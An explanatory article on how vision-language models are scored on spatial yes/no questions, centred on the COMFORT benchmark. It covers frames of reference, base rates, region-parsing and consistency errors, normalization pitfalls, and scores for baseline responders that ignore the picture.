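# Measuring how vision-language models answer spatial questions: accuracy, region-parsing error, consistency and object hallucination

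## Spatial yes/no questions and how they are put to a model

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Chat assistants that can discuss an uploaded photograph run on these models. To test how well a model handles space, researchers often show it a picture and ask a yes/no question, such as "Is the red ball to the left of the blue ball?" If the researchers built the scene themselves, they know where both balls are, so a program can grade thousands of yes/no answers without a human judge.

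A single answer is hard to interpret. To answer correctly from the image, a model has to find both balls, tell which is which, work out the direction from one to the other, determine whose left the question means, and decide whether a ball that is mostly behind and only slightly to the left still counts. An error at any step can produce the same wrong "No". A model that does none of this will still be right about half the time if about half the correct answers are yes. Evaluations therefore report several measures, and a model can do well on one and very badly on another.

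The fullest example is COMFORT, the Consistent Multilingual Frame of Reference Test, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* They ran it on nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still the clearest one to learn from.

### From next-word probabilities to a yes probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Before it writes the next token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after the question about the red ball a model gives 0.54 to "Yes", 0.06 to "No", and spreads the remaining 0.40 over other openings such as "The" or "It" (the figures are invented). The yes probability is the share that "Yes" holds of the first two numbers:

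0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90

The division leaves a comparison of only the two answers, regardless of how likely the model was to start with another word.

One reason Zhang and colleagues give for looking beyond a model's written answers is that language models lean towards affirmative answers, as Dentella, Günther and Leivada found in 2023. Suppose a model is asked whether a ball is on the left, and its probability of answering yes is 0.95 when the ball is on the left and 0.70 when it is on the right. It says yes both times, so its text shows no grasp of "left", but the drop in probability shows that something inside the model responds to where the ball is. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a model's internal states encode) and performance (what it says), and most of their measures aim at competence. Competence is reasonable to measure, but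 a user who sees only the text gets no benefit from a drop in probability that doesn't change the answer.

The other attraction is that space is continuous. As a ball moves from the left of another ball to a place behind it, "left" becomes a less accurate description of its position. A probability can fall gradually to reflect this, while a yes-or-no answer can only switch from one to the other.

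### Whose left?

In a spatial description, the referent is the object a speaker wants to locate, and the relatum is the object the speaker locates it relative to. In "the ball is to the left of the car", the ball is the referent and the car is the relatum.

The sentence also needs a frame of reference, which is a viewpoint and a set of axes that fix what "left" or "in front" means. Shusterman and Li, in *A framework for work on frames of reference*, compare it to a grid of coordinate axes laid over space, with directions taken from some entity, such as a person.

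One scene in COMFORT shows how much the choice matters. A car stands in the middle, facing left as the camera sees it. A ball lies on the far side of the car, and a woman in the scene faces right.

- From the camera's viewpoint, the ball is behind the car.
- From the woman's viewpoint, it is to the left of the car, because someone who faces right in the picture has the far side of the scene on her left.
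- From the car's own viewpoint, the ball is on the right, where a driver would find it on looking out of the right-hand window.

The correct answer to "Is the ball to the left of the car?" is yes from the woman's viewpoint and no from the camera's or the car's, and the question doesn't specify which to use. English speakers usually default to the camera's viewpoint, which is their own view of the scene, so an evaluation that doesn't state the viewpoint partly tests whether the model also defaults to it.

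The standard classification comes from Levinson's *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (1996), which sorts the frames that languages use into three types. An intrinsic frame relates two things, the referent and the relatum, and takes its directions from the relatum's own parts. For example, a car has a front, so something can be to the car's right. A relative frame relates three things, adding a viewer distinct from the relatum. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north.

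Moving the viewer or the objects distinguishes the relative, absolute and intrinsic frames of reference. *Can language restructure cognition?* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2004) uses the example of a fork and a spoon on a table. "The fork is to the left of the spoon" is a relative description, because it is true for a diner on one side of the table but false once the diner walks round to the other. "The fork is north of the spoon" is absolute and stays true wherever the diner sits. An intrinsic description also stays true when the diner moves, but it can become false if someone turns the relatum (here, the spoon). COMFORT omits the absolute frame on the grounds that it causes little ambiguity.

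Levinson's scheme puts the camera's "left" and the woman's "left" in one class, since both involve a viewer, a referent and a relatum. Shusterman and Li object that changing the viewer changes the frame, and their distinction is more useful for testing a model. COMFORT also separates the two, so it has three frames: the camera's, the woman's (the "addressee" in the paper) and the relatum's own.

Newer models still have trouble here. *Frame Evidence* (October 2026), a set of test questions, includes groups that keep the pictures and the two objects fixed and change only the frame. The strongest set-up answered half of all the questions correctly but got all three frames right in only 3 of 48 groups.

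### What is "in front of" a ball?

Unlike a car, a ball or a tree has no front of its own, so a viewer who says "in front of the tree" has to assign it one, and languages differ in how they do this. In Levinson's example, the English sentence "the cat is in front of the tree" means the cat is between the viewer and the tree. The corresponding sentence in Hausa, a West African language, means the cat is on the far side, where an English speaker would say "behind". Tamil treats front and back as English does, but on the relevant reading its "left side of the tree" is the side on the viewer's right.

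The three conventions have geometrical names, after what happens to the viewer's own axes on their way to the relatum:

| Convention | "In front of" the tree | "To the left of" the tree | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated: the axes slide over unchanged | Beyond the tree | Viewer's left | Hausa |
| Rotated: the axes turn by 180 degrees | Between viewer and tree | Viewer's right | Tamil |
| Reflected: only front and back swap | Between viewer and tree | Viewer's left | English |

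Levinson described the English system as if the viewer's axes were drawn on a sheet of acetate, which is then flipped over and laid on the tree. He doubted that this was the best analysis of English, but it gives the right directions, and COMFORT uses it.

The language labels describe tendencies. In *Turn around to have a look?*, Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015) showed speakers of four languages sketches of an observer and two objects seen from above, and asked them to describe the arrangement from the observer's position. When both objects were in front of the observer and the reference object had no front of its own, 63.6 per cent of the US English speakers' answers fitted the reflected convention and 24.6 per cent fitted the translated one, with each percentage based on the items that could identify that convention. The reflected convention had a larger lead in German, at 79.7 per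 cent, while the translated one led in Tongan, at 54.8 per cent.

The choice of convention affects which answers are graded as correct. If a red ball is between the camera and a blue ball, an answer key based on the English convention says the red ball is in front of the blue one, while a key based on the Hausa convention says it is behind. Graded with the English key, a model that had learned the Hausa convention would do well on left and right but get almost all the front and behind questions wrong, which is a different failure from not seeing the balls. COMFORT can distinguish these failures, as a test with a single key cannot, because it compares each model's answers with all three conventions and looks for the best fit. Judging by the American answers, a single key would also mark a fair number of people wrong for reasonable answers.

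### The COMFORT pictures and prompts

Zhang and colleagues built their scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program. In each scene, the referent starts directly in front of the relatum and circles it at a constant distance in steps of 10 degrees, which gives 36 pictures. At most of these positions the referent lies between the exact directions, so a model has to judge how far a direction such as "left" extends.

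Each picture has questions about four relations: to the left of, to the right of, in front of and behind. Each scene also comes in five variants. One is the plain scene, and the other four, according to Zhang and colleagues' conference poster, add a distractor object or change the object colour, the object size or the camera position.

The test has two parts, COMFORT-BALL and COMFORT-CAR. COMFORT-BALL uses a red ball as referent and a blue ball as relatum (an appendix table swaps these roles). Neither ball has a front, so this part isolates the question of conventions. COMFORT-CAR uses a basketball as referent and ten relata that have fronts: a horse, a car, a bench, a laptop, a rubber duck, a chair, a dog, a sofa, a bed and a bicycle. The woman is in every CAR scene and always faces right, while the relatum faces left or right. Ten relata with two facings each would account for the paper's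 20 object combinations.

| | COMFORT-BALL | COMFORT-CAR |
|---|---|---|
| Object combinations | 1 | 20 |
| Variants | 5 | 5 |
| Relations | 4 | 4 |
| Positions on the circle | 36 | 36 |
| Prompts | 1 | 4 |
| Test cases | 720 | 57,600 |

The four CAR prompts differ only in their opening words. One is the question alone, "Is [A] [relation] [B]?" The others begin "From the camera's viewpoint", "From the woman's viewpoint" or, with a car as relatum, "From the car's viewpoint". The prompt without a viewpoint shows which frame a model uses by default, and the other three show whether it can change frames when asked. BALL uses only the camera prompt.

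COMFORT has fewer distinct pictures than its case counts suggest. Dividing out the relations and prompts leaves 180 pictures in BALL and 3,600 in CAR (calculated from the design, not reported in the paper). All 180 BALL pictures show essentially the same two balls, so a quirk in how a model handles red and blue balls would affect all 720 cases. The scenes are also easier in one respect, because the camera looks down from high up and objects rarely hide one another. This means COMFORT cannot test how models handle languages in which the choice of a word for "behind" depends partly on whether one object hides another.

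These counts are for English. Zhang and colleagues also asked one model, GPT-4o, the questions in 109 languages, using machine-translated prompts and only pictures of the four exact directions.

### Base rate, or what a score is worth

The base rate of a test is the share of its questions for which the correct answer is yes. If the answer to 90 of 100 questions is yes, a program that always answers yes scores 90 per cent. A model that scores 85 per cent on that test does worse than this program. On a test with a base rate of 50 per cent, the same score would be strong evidence that the model is using the image.

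For COMFORT, the base rate depends on where "left" stops being true. Psychologists use the term "region of acceptability" for the range of positions where a spatial word applies. Zhang and colleagues take this region to be the half-circle centred on the exact direction, excluding its two end points. They measure a position by its deviation angle, the angle between the exact direction named in the question and the actual direction from relatum to referent. A ball at 80 degrees still counts as left, but one at 90 degrees does not. A ball midway between front and left counts as both, which matches how people talk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real regions vary from person to person and are not neat half-circles.

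With steps of 10 degrees, 17 of the 36 positions fall inside the region and 19 outside. The base rate is therefore 17/36, or 47.2 per cent, which is the accuracy Zhang and colleagues list for a hypothetical model that always answers yes. A model that always answers no would score 52.8 per cent, so an accuracy of 50 per cent on COMFORT falls between the scores of two strategies that ignore the image.

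Each measure needs its own comparison with responders that always say yes or answer at random. Most readers already suspect that 50% accuracy on a yes/no test is worth little, but the baselines for other measures are less obvious. A responder that always says yes gets a perfect score on any measure that rewards unchanging answers. One that answers at random gets a middling score on nearly every measure, and readers can't tell from the score alone that it is worthless.

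Higher values are better for accuracy, object F1, joint correctness and sensitivity, and lower values are better for any measure with "error", "noise" or "spread" in its name.

- Accuracy: the share of questions that the model answers correctly.
- Region-parsing error: how far the model's yes probabilities, once rescaled to run from 0 to 1, lie from a reference curve over the circle of positions.
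- Prediction noise: how jagged the model's yes probabilities are as the referent moves round the circle.
- Variant spread: how much the prediction shifts when only colour, size or a distractor changes.
- Symmetry error: how much the predictions differ between mirror-image positions, such as 40 degrees to either side of straight ahead.
- Opposition error: how far the predictions for two opposite words, such as "left" and "right", are from adding up to 1.
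- Object F1: how well the model tells objects that are in the picture from objects that are not.
- Joint correctness: the share of linked question sets in which every answer is right.
- Sensitivity and criterion: how well the model separates yes-cases from no-cases, and how strongly it leans towards one answer whatever the case.

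## How each measure is computed from the model's answers

COMFORT's angle-based measures are all computed from one curve, which gives the probability p of a yes answer at each deviation angle θ as the referent circles the relatum. The real test uses 36 positions on the circle, but the invented example below uses eight so that the formulas can be worked through by hand. A model answers the question "Is the red ball to the left of the blue ball?" for eight pictures, and the red ball moves 45 degrees further around the blue ball in each. Positive angles run from the left towards the camera, so in the English convention 90 degrees is in front and −90 degrees is behind.

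| Position of red ball | θ | Yes probability p | Correct answer | Normalized p̂ | Hemisphere curve | Cosine curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind right | −135° | 0.45 | No | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Behind | −90° | 0.60 | No | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Behind left | −45° | 0.75 | Yes | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Left | 0° | 0.90 | Yes | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Front left | 45° | 0.85 | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.85 |
| In front | 90° | 0.70 | No | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
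| Front right | 135° | 0.55 | No | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Right | 180° | 0.40 | No | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |

### Accuracy

Accuracy uses the yes probability without adjustment. Zhang and colleagues count a probability above 0.5 as a yes and anything else as a no, then compare the answer with the key. The model in the example answers yes at six positions, three of them correctly, and no at the other two, both correctly, so its accuracy is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. A program that always answers no would have the same accuracy on these eight pictures.

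The model's probabilities distinguish left from other positions better than that program does, though. Its lowest yes probability for a position on the left is 0.75, and its highest for any other position is 0.70. If the threshold were 0.72 instead of 0.5, all eight answers would be right. Accuracy at a fixed threshold depends on both how well a model orders the positions and how strongly it leans towards yes. It also ignores confidence, so a yes probability of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99.

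### Normalization

To take out the lean towards yes, Zhang and colleagues rescale the probabilities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

p̂ = (p − lowest p) / (highest p − lowest p)

In the example, the lowest value is 0.40 and the highest is 0.90, so the 0.70 for the ball in front becomes (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.6.

The remaining angle-based measures all use p̂ in place of p. Adding the same amount to every probability, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change p̂, so these measures depend on the shape of the curve and not on its height or range.

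### Region-parsing error

Region-parsing error is the typical distance between the normalized curve and a reference curve λ, which gives the ideal value at each angle. For n positions:

region-parsing error = √[ (1/n) × Σ (p̂ − λ)² ]

Σ means "add up over all positions". Squaring the distances before averaging gives one large miss more weight than several small ones. A score of 0 means the two curves coincide. COMFORT's tables show all the error scores multiplied by 100, so a published 20.0 is 0.200 on the scale used here.

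Zhang and colleagues use two reference curves:

- Hemisphere: λ = 1 if θ lies strictly between −90 and 90 degrees, and 0 otherwise.
- Cosine: λ = (cos θ + 1) / 2, which falls smoothly from 1 at the exact direction, through 0.5 at a right angle, to 0 at the opposite direction.

In the example, the squared distances from the hemisphere curve add up to 0.72. Dividing by 8 gives 0.09, and the square root gives an error of 0.30. Most of this error comes from the positions in front and behind, where the hemisphere value is 0 and the model's values are 0.6 and 0.4. The cosine curve is 0.5 at both positions, and the error against it is 0.095.

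The choice of curve can reverse how two models rank. On the "left" questions in COMFORT-BALL, XComposer2, one of the nine models, had a hemisphere error of 11.3 and a cosine error of 20.1, while LLaVA-1.5-7B had 25.3 and 11.9. XComposer2 switched sharply between yes and no, while LLaVA's probabilities changed gradually. No model can do very well on both measures, because the two reference curves are 0.24 apart over COMFORT's 36 positions. A model's two errors must add up to at least that distance (calculated from the formulas, not reported in the paper).

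Zhang and colleagues use the same measure to determine which convention a model follows. They compute each error twice, once with the reference curve centred on the direction given by the viewer's own axes and once with the curve turned by 180 degrees. In the example, turning the cosine curve raises the error from 0.095 to 0.69, which leaves little doubt about which direction this model takes as "left". For each of the three conventions, they then average the four errors, one per relation. If one average is clearly the lowest, they count that convention as the model's preference.

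### Do people's regions look like either curve?

Both curves are based on geometry, not fitted to people's judgements. Zhang and colleagues take the underlying psychological theory from Logan and Sadler (1996), who propose that a person mentally places a spatial template over the scene, centred on the relatum and aligned with the frame of reference. The template marks off the region of acceptability. Zhang and colleagues cite Carlson-Radvansky and Logan (1997) for the half-circle, and Franklin, Henkel and Zangas (1995) for the caveat that people's regions are not neat half-circles. They add that the regions are not separate quarter-circles either. In their discussion of limitations, they acknowledge that both curves are analytical choices that may miss human biases, and that the four relations may not have regions of equal size.

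Taken literally, both curves give odd results. On the hemisphere curve, a ball at 80 degrees, almost straight in front, is as good an example of "left" as a ball at 0 degrees. On the cosine curve, a ball straight in front is half left, and a ball at 120 degrees, on the right-hand side, is still a quarter left.

The boundary also affects accuracy, because the answer key depends on it. If "left" covered only the quarter-circle within 45 degrees of the exact direction, the correct answer would change at 8 of the 36 positions. A model whose answers all matched COMFORT's key would then score 78 per cent (calculated from the design). Small differences in accuracy near the top of the scale may therefore reflect where a model's boundary lies, and people differ on where to put it. Asking people about the same pictures would give a better key than either curve.

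### The two "consistency" scores are errors

COMFORT has two further scores, "spatial symmetric consistency" and "spatial opposite consistency". Despite their names, both are error scores that rise as a model becomes less consistent, and 0 is the best possible value.

Symmetry error compares positions at equal angles on either side of the exact direction. Two balls that are each 45 degrees from exact left, one towards the camera and one away from it, should be equally "left".

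symmetry error = √[ (2/(n − 2)) × Σ (p̂(θ) − p̂(−θ))² ], adding over pairs

The positions at 0 and 180 degrees have no partner. The other n − 2 positions form (n − 2)/2 pairs, so the formula gives the root mean square difference within a pair. The example has three pairs, and the two values in each differ by 0.2 (0.9 and 0.7, for instance), so the symmetry error is 0.20.

The conference text of the paper has n − 1 in place of the n − 2 that appears in another version by Zhang and colleagues. With n − 1, the example gives a typical difference of 0.185, which cannot be right because every difference is 0.2. For a circle of 36 positions, the choice changes the score by only about 1.4 per cent, too little to affect any comparison between models.

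Opposition error uses two questions about the same picture. The more a ball is on the left, the less it should be on the right, so the two normalized probabilities should add up to 1:

opposition error = √[ (1/n) × Σ (p̂ for "left" + p̂ for "right" − 1)² ]

Zhang and colleagues describe the two test cases as having the same deviation angle, which is true only if both angles are measured from one fixed direction. But they define the angle as starting from the direction named in the question, so a ball at 0 degrees for "left" is at 180 degrees for "right". Their intention is clear from their explanation in words, which describes accepting and rejecting the same sample.

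Working this out for the example takes a second curve. Suppose the model also answers "Is the red ball to the right of the blue ball?" for the same eight pictures:

| Position of red ball | "Left": p | "Right": p | "Left": p̂ | "Right": p̂ | Sum of p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind right | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Behind | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Behind left | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
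| Left | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Front left | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| In front | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Front right | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every sum is 0.1 away from 1, so the opposition error is only 0.10. But this model answers yes to "right" in all eight pictures, and in six of them it answers that the red ball is both to the left and to the right of the blue one. With the original probabilities in the formula, the error would be 0.37. A low opposition error means that one curve goes down as the other goes up, but the model can still contradict itself.

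A model can also be consistent without being correct. One that exactly reversed left and right could get 0 on both measures, since its two curves would be symmetrical and would add up to 1 everywhere. Conversely, a model that followed the hemisphere key exactly could not get 0 for opposition, because when the ball is straight in front or straight behind, the key's answer to both questions is no, and the sum is 0 instead of 1.

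### Variant spread and prediction noise

Variant spread comes from pictures that differ only in details that should not matter. For each angle, Zhang and colleagues take the standard deviation of p̂ across the variants of a scene, and then average these standard deviations over all the angles:

variant spread = average over θ of the standard deviation of p̂(θ) across variants

If four variants give 0.8 at some angle and the fifth gives 0.3, the standard deviation at that angle is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues mention colour, size and distractors when they define the measure, but they don't say whether the variant with a different camera position counts. It would be better to leave that variant out, because moving the camera can change which answer is correct from the camera's viewpoint.

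Prediction noise is about jaggedness. If a ball moves by 10 degrees, the yes probability should change only a little, so a model with a good grasp of "left" should produce a smooth curve. The measure compares the curve with a smoothed copy of itself:

prediction noise = √[ (1/n) × Σ (p̂ − smoothed p̂)² ]

A Butterworth low-pass filter, a standard signal-processing tool, does the smoothing by keeping slow changes and weakening fast ones. The cosine curve changes slowly, rising and falling once in a full circle. A curve that alternates up and down at every step changes as fast as 36 positions allow. Between these extremes, the cutoff sets the frequency around which the filter starts to weaken changes substantially, and the order sets how abruptly it does so.

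Zhang and colleagues give neither the filter's order nor its cutoff in the paper. Their evaluation code is public, but its instructions don't include these settings either, so anyone who wants to reproduce the scores has to look for them in the code itself. The settings can greatly change the noise score. For example, an otherwise smooth curve might have a ripple that peaks six times per circle and goes 0.1 above and below the underlying trend. With a second-order filter, the ripple adds about 0.054 to the noise score at a cutoff of three cycles per circle, but about 0.002 at a cutoff of twelve (both figures leave out any delay in the filter). The noise scores of two models in the same table are comparable if the settings were the same for both, but a noise score on its own means very little.

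The published noise scores for mBLIP-BLOOMZ, 54.1 on COMFORT-BALL and 60.7 on COMFORT-CAR (0.541 and 0.607), are higher than expected. For values between 0 and 1, the score cannot exceed 0.5 if the filter smooths a curve without delaying it or distorting its ends. The most likely explanation is that the filter ran over each curve in only one direction, which makes the smoothed copy lag behind the original. In that case, even a perfectly smooth curve scores above 0, and the score partly reflects how steep the curve is, as well as how jagged. Under any settings, a sharp switch from yes to no at 90 degrees raises the score, even though the hemisphere curve prescribes that switch.

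### What rescaling can hide

Normalization reveals what a model knows despite a habit of saying yes. Suppose a model's yes probability is always 0.9 + 0.1 × the cosine curve, so it rises from 0.9 when the ball is on the opposite side to 1.0 when the ball is exactly where the question places it. The model says yes to every question, so its accuracy on COMFORT is 47.2 per cent. After normalization, its curve is identical to the cosine curve and its cosine error is 0.

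In the real test, something close to this happened with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the COMFORT-BALL "left" questions. Its accuracy was 47.2 per cent, the same as a program that always says yes, but its cosine error of 11.9 was the lowest of the nine models. XComposer2 answered 97.8 per cent of the same questions correctly and had a cosine error of 20.1. LLaVA's low error is meaningful evidence about what its internal states encode, because its probabilities would be unlikely to follow the ball's position so closely by chance. But someone using cosine error to decide which model to ask where the ball is would choose LLaVA over the more accurate XComposer2.

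Normalization can also make a small variation look large. If a model's yes probability varies between 0.98 and 0.99 for reasons unrelated to the ball, normalization stretches that variation by a factor of 100 to cover the whole scale from 0 to 1. The model then gets poor scores for noise, symmetry and variant spread, even though it gives the same confident yes every time. A reader cannot distinguish it from a model that swings between certain yes and certain no by looking at the normalized scores alone. Publishing the range of the original probabilities next to each score would solve this.

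If the probability never changes, the normalization formula divides zero by zero. The published hemisphere error for COMFORT's always-yes responder is 68.7. A normalized probability of 0 everywhere gives the same value, so normalization seems to have turned a constant yes into a constant no.

Normalization is also sensitive to a single extreme value, because the lowest and highest probabilities set the scale for all the others. In the eight-position example, if the yes probability for the ball on the right falls from 0.40 to 0 and nothing else changes, the model has improved, because it gives the same correct no with more confidence. Accuracy stays at 62.5 per cent, but the other seven normalized values move closer together near the top of the scale. The cosine error rises from 0.095 to 0.24, while the symmetry error falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

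### One range for each curve, or one for all?

How much these problems affect the scores depends on which probabilities the lowest and highest values come from. If they come from each curve separately, every curve is stretched to run from 0 to 1, however flat it was. If they come from all of a model's test cases, a flat curve stays flat as long as some other curve varies more, but a single extreme picture affects every score the model gets.

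The choice of range changes the results. In the example with "left" and "right", the opposition error is 0.10 with separate ranges and 0.14 with a common range from 0.40 to 0.92. Variant spread is even more sensitive to this choice. If changing the colour of a ball lowered every yes probability by 0.2, separate ranges would remove the difference and give a spread of 0, while a common range would give a spread above 0.

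Zhang and colleagues write that they normalize "across all image-prompt pairs", which seems to mean a common range, and their conference poster has the same wording. But their published scores for random answers fit a separate range for each curve better. Calculated from the formulas, with probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and 36 positions per curve, separate ranges should give an opposition error of about 43 and a symmetry error of about 42.5 (both multiplied by 100). A common range over hundreds of cases should give about 41 and 40. The published figures are 44.2 and 42.5. This is weak evidence of how the nine models' scores were normalized, because each random trial may have consisted of just one curve, in which case the two methods are the same.

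## What responders that ignore the picture would score

COMFORT's main results table includes two baselines that ignore the picture. One averages 30 trials of random answers, and the other answers yes to every question. They are included because a model's error score of 45, for example, would be hard to judge without them.

The always-yes row is also useful because some real models favour yes. *VaPR* (2025) found that three families of vision-language models favoured yes on paired questions and pictures, even where the correct answer was no. After the extra training that *VaPR* tested, the same kinds of model said no more often than yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tested language models on questions without pictures, found that some leaned strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. A fair comparison therefore also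 needs an always-no responder and an undecided one, whose yes probability is always 0.5.

Three more imaginary responders do use the picture:

- The perfect yes/no responder has a yes probability of 1 wherever COMFORT's answer key says yes, and 0 everywhere else.
- The perfect graded responder follows the cosine reference curve exactly.
- The reversed graded responder follows the cosine curve for the opposite direction, so it is surest that a ball is on the left when the ball is on the right.

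The table below gives their scores over COMFORT's 36 positions, with errors multiplied by 100 as in the paper. All figures are calculated from the formulas, not copied from the paper's two rows. Normalization is undefined for a probability that never changes, so the first three rows use the original probabilities.

| Responder | Accuracy (%) | Cosine error | Hemisphere error | Symmetry error | Opposition error | Variant spread | Prediction noise |
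|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 47.2 | 61.2 | 72.6 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always no | 52.8 | 61.2 | 68.7 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided (always 0.5) | 52.8 | 35.4 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 50.0 | 45.6 | 57.7 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 28.9 | Depends on filter |
| Perfect yes/no | 100 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 | 23.6 | 0 | Depends on filter |
| Perfect graded | 100 | 0 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Depends on filter |
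| Reversed graded | 5.6 | 70.7 | 83.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Depends on filter |

### Answers that never change

The accuracies of always-yes and always-no follow from the base rate of 17/36. The undecided responder gets the same accuracy as always-no because COMFORT counts a yes probability of exactly 0.5 as a no.

For the cosine error, take the always-yes responder first. Its probability is 1, and the cosine curve is (1 + cos θ)/2, so the gap at angle θ is (1 − cos θ)/2. Over the 36 positions, cos θ averages 0 and cos² θ averages 1/2. The average squared gap is therefore

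(1 − 0 + 1/2) / 4 = 0.375

and its square root is 0.612. For always-no the gap is (1 + cos θ)/2, which gives the same result. The undecided responder's gap is only (cos θ)/2. Its average square is 1/8, and the square root of that is 0.354.

A responder that always says yes differs from the hemisphere curve by 1 at the 19 of 36 positions where the correct answer is no, so its error is √(19/36), or 0.726. One that always says no differs by 1 at the other 17, so its error is √(17/36), or 0.687. The undecided responder differs by 0.5 at every position, so its error is 0.5.

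Constant answers get perfect scores for symmetry, variant spread and noise, because all three measure changes in the answer. A model could therefore improve on all three by relying less on the picture. Opposition error detects responders that always say yes or always say no, because it compares two questions that should have opposite answers. The probabilities of "yes" for "left" and "right" should add up to 1, but they add up to 2 for always-yes and 0 for always-no. Both sums are off by 1 at every position, so both responders get the worst possible score of 100.

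The undecided responder passes this check because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. A responder that looks only at the words of the question, and always says yes to "left" and no to "right", also passes, with an opposition error of 0 and an average accuracy of 50 per cent on the two relations. Opposition error therefore detects only some of the responders that ignore the picture. The two region-parsing errors detect all the constant responders, because a flat line cannot follow either reference curve.

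### The right floor for accuracy

Many evaluations compare accuracy with random guessing, but a constant answer can score higher than guessing. The gap is small on COMFORT, where always answering "no" scores 52.8 per cent and random answers score 50 per cent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes and objects, used two tasks with three options each. Random guessing would score a third, but always picking the position that was most often correct would score 35 per cent on one task and 39 per cent on the other. Several small vision-language models chose the same position nearly every time and got exactly those scores.

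Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, build the constant answer into the score. For each type of question they take the accuracy b of the constant-answer baseline and report

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

so that 0 means no better than a constant answer and 1 means all correct. Across ten recent models, raw accuracy ran from 41.3 to 68.9 per cent, while adjusted accuracy ran from 4.8 to 50.7. The weakest model had answered two questions in five correctly, but it could have done almost as well without the pictures.

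If b is set to 52.8 per cent, the accuracy of always answering no, an accuracy of 60 per cent on COMFORT becomes an adjusted 15 per cent, and always answering yes scores minus 12 per cent. The adjustment only removes the advantage of a constant answer, so a responder that varies its answer with the wording of the question could still score above 0.

The floor also depends on which responses a test allows. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a test in which models explore a scene before they answer, includes some unanswerable questions on which the right response is to abstain. Its random guesser never abstains, so it gets all of these wrong and scores 26.2 overall, compared with 28.0 on the answerable questions. Those scores imply that about 6 per cent of the questions are unanswerable, so a responder that always abstained would score about 6, well below random guessing.

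### Random answers

The random responder draws each yes probability evenly from the range between 0 and 1. Its average squared error has two parts. One is the squared distance from its average answer, 0.5, to the reference curve, which is exactly the squared error of the undecided responder. The other is the variance of the draws, which is 1/12 for an even draw between 0 and 1. This gives:

- cosine error = √(1/8 + 1/12) = 0.456
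- hemisphere error = √(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.577

Symmetry error compares two independent draws. The variance of their difference is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, so the error is √(1/6), or 0.408. Opposition error is also 0.408, because the sum of two independent draws averages 1 and has the same variance of 1/6. Variant spread is the standard deviation of a single draw, √(1/12), or 0.289.

The undecided responder beats the random one on every error measure, although neither has any information about the ball. This is reasonable, because a responder that knows nothing should say so instead of guessing at random. Forecasters are used to this result. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI models predict events, notes that a forecast of 0.5 always gets a Brier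 score of 0.25, and that forecasters do best on average by giving their true probability.

Hemisphere error is the square root of an average Brier score, with COMFORT's answer key as the outcome, so the undecided responder scores 100 × √0.25 = 50.0. A responder that always gave the base rate, b, would do slightly better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives its expected Brier score as b(1 − b), so with b = 17/36 its hemisphere error would be 49.9.

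The parallel with forecasting fails under normalization, which magnifies small variations. If an undecided responder's probability varies randomly between 0.49 and 0.51, and each curve is normalized over its own range, the cosine error rises from 35.4 to about 46.5. Similar variation in an always-yes responder would cut its opposition error from 100 to about 43, a large apparent improvement caused only by the random variation. Real models rarely give the same probability twice, so a model that says yes to everything may not match the scores in the always-yes row. Its accuracy of 47.2 per cent is a more reliable sign that it always says yes.

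COMFORT's published scores for random answers differ slightly from the calculated ones:

| Measure | Calculated | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine error | 45.6 | 46.3 |
| Hemisphere error | 57.7 | 58.7 |
| Symmetry error | 40.8 | 42.5 |
| Opposition error | 40.8 | 44.2 |
| Variant spread | 28.9 | 28.3 |

Normalization probably explains most of the first four differences. The lowest of 36 random draws is usually a little above 0 and the highest a little below 1, so stretching the curve to span 0 to 1 spreads the values out. When each curve is normalized by its own range, the expected cosine and hemisphere errors rise to about 46.5 and 58.4, and the expected symmetry and opposition errors rise by about two points. Chance variation over 30 trials can account for the rest.

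The published spread is lower than the calculated one because the standard deviation of a limited number of draws tends to be lower than that of the full distribution. With thirty draws at each angle, the average spread would be 28.3 without stretching, which is the published figure, and about 30 with stretching. The published spread therefore seems to come from unstretched values and the opposition error from stretched ones. The paper does not describe the random trials in enough detail to explain the mismatch.

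### How low or high can a blind score go?

The same algebra limits the error of every responder whose answers do not depend on the ball's position. Its average squared cosine error is 1/8 plus the average of (p − 0.5)². Because p is between 0 and 1, the second term is between 0 and 1/4. The cosine error is therefore between 35.4, the undecided responder's score, and 61.2, the score of always-yes and always-no. For hemisphere error, the limits are 49.9 and 72.6.

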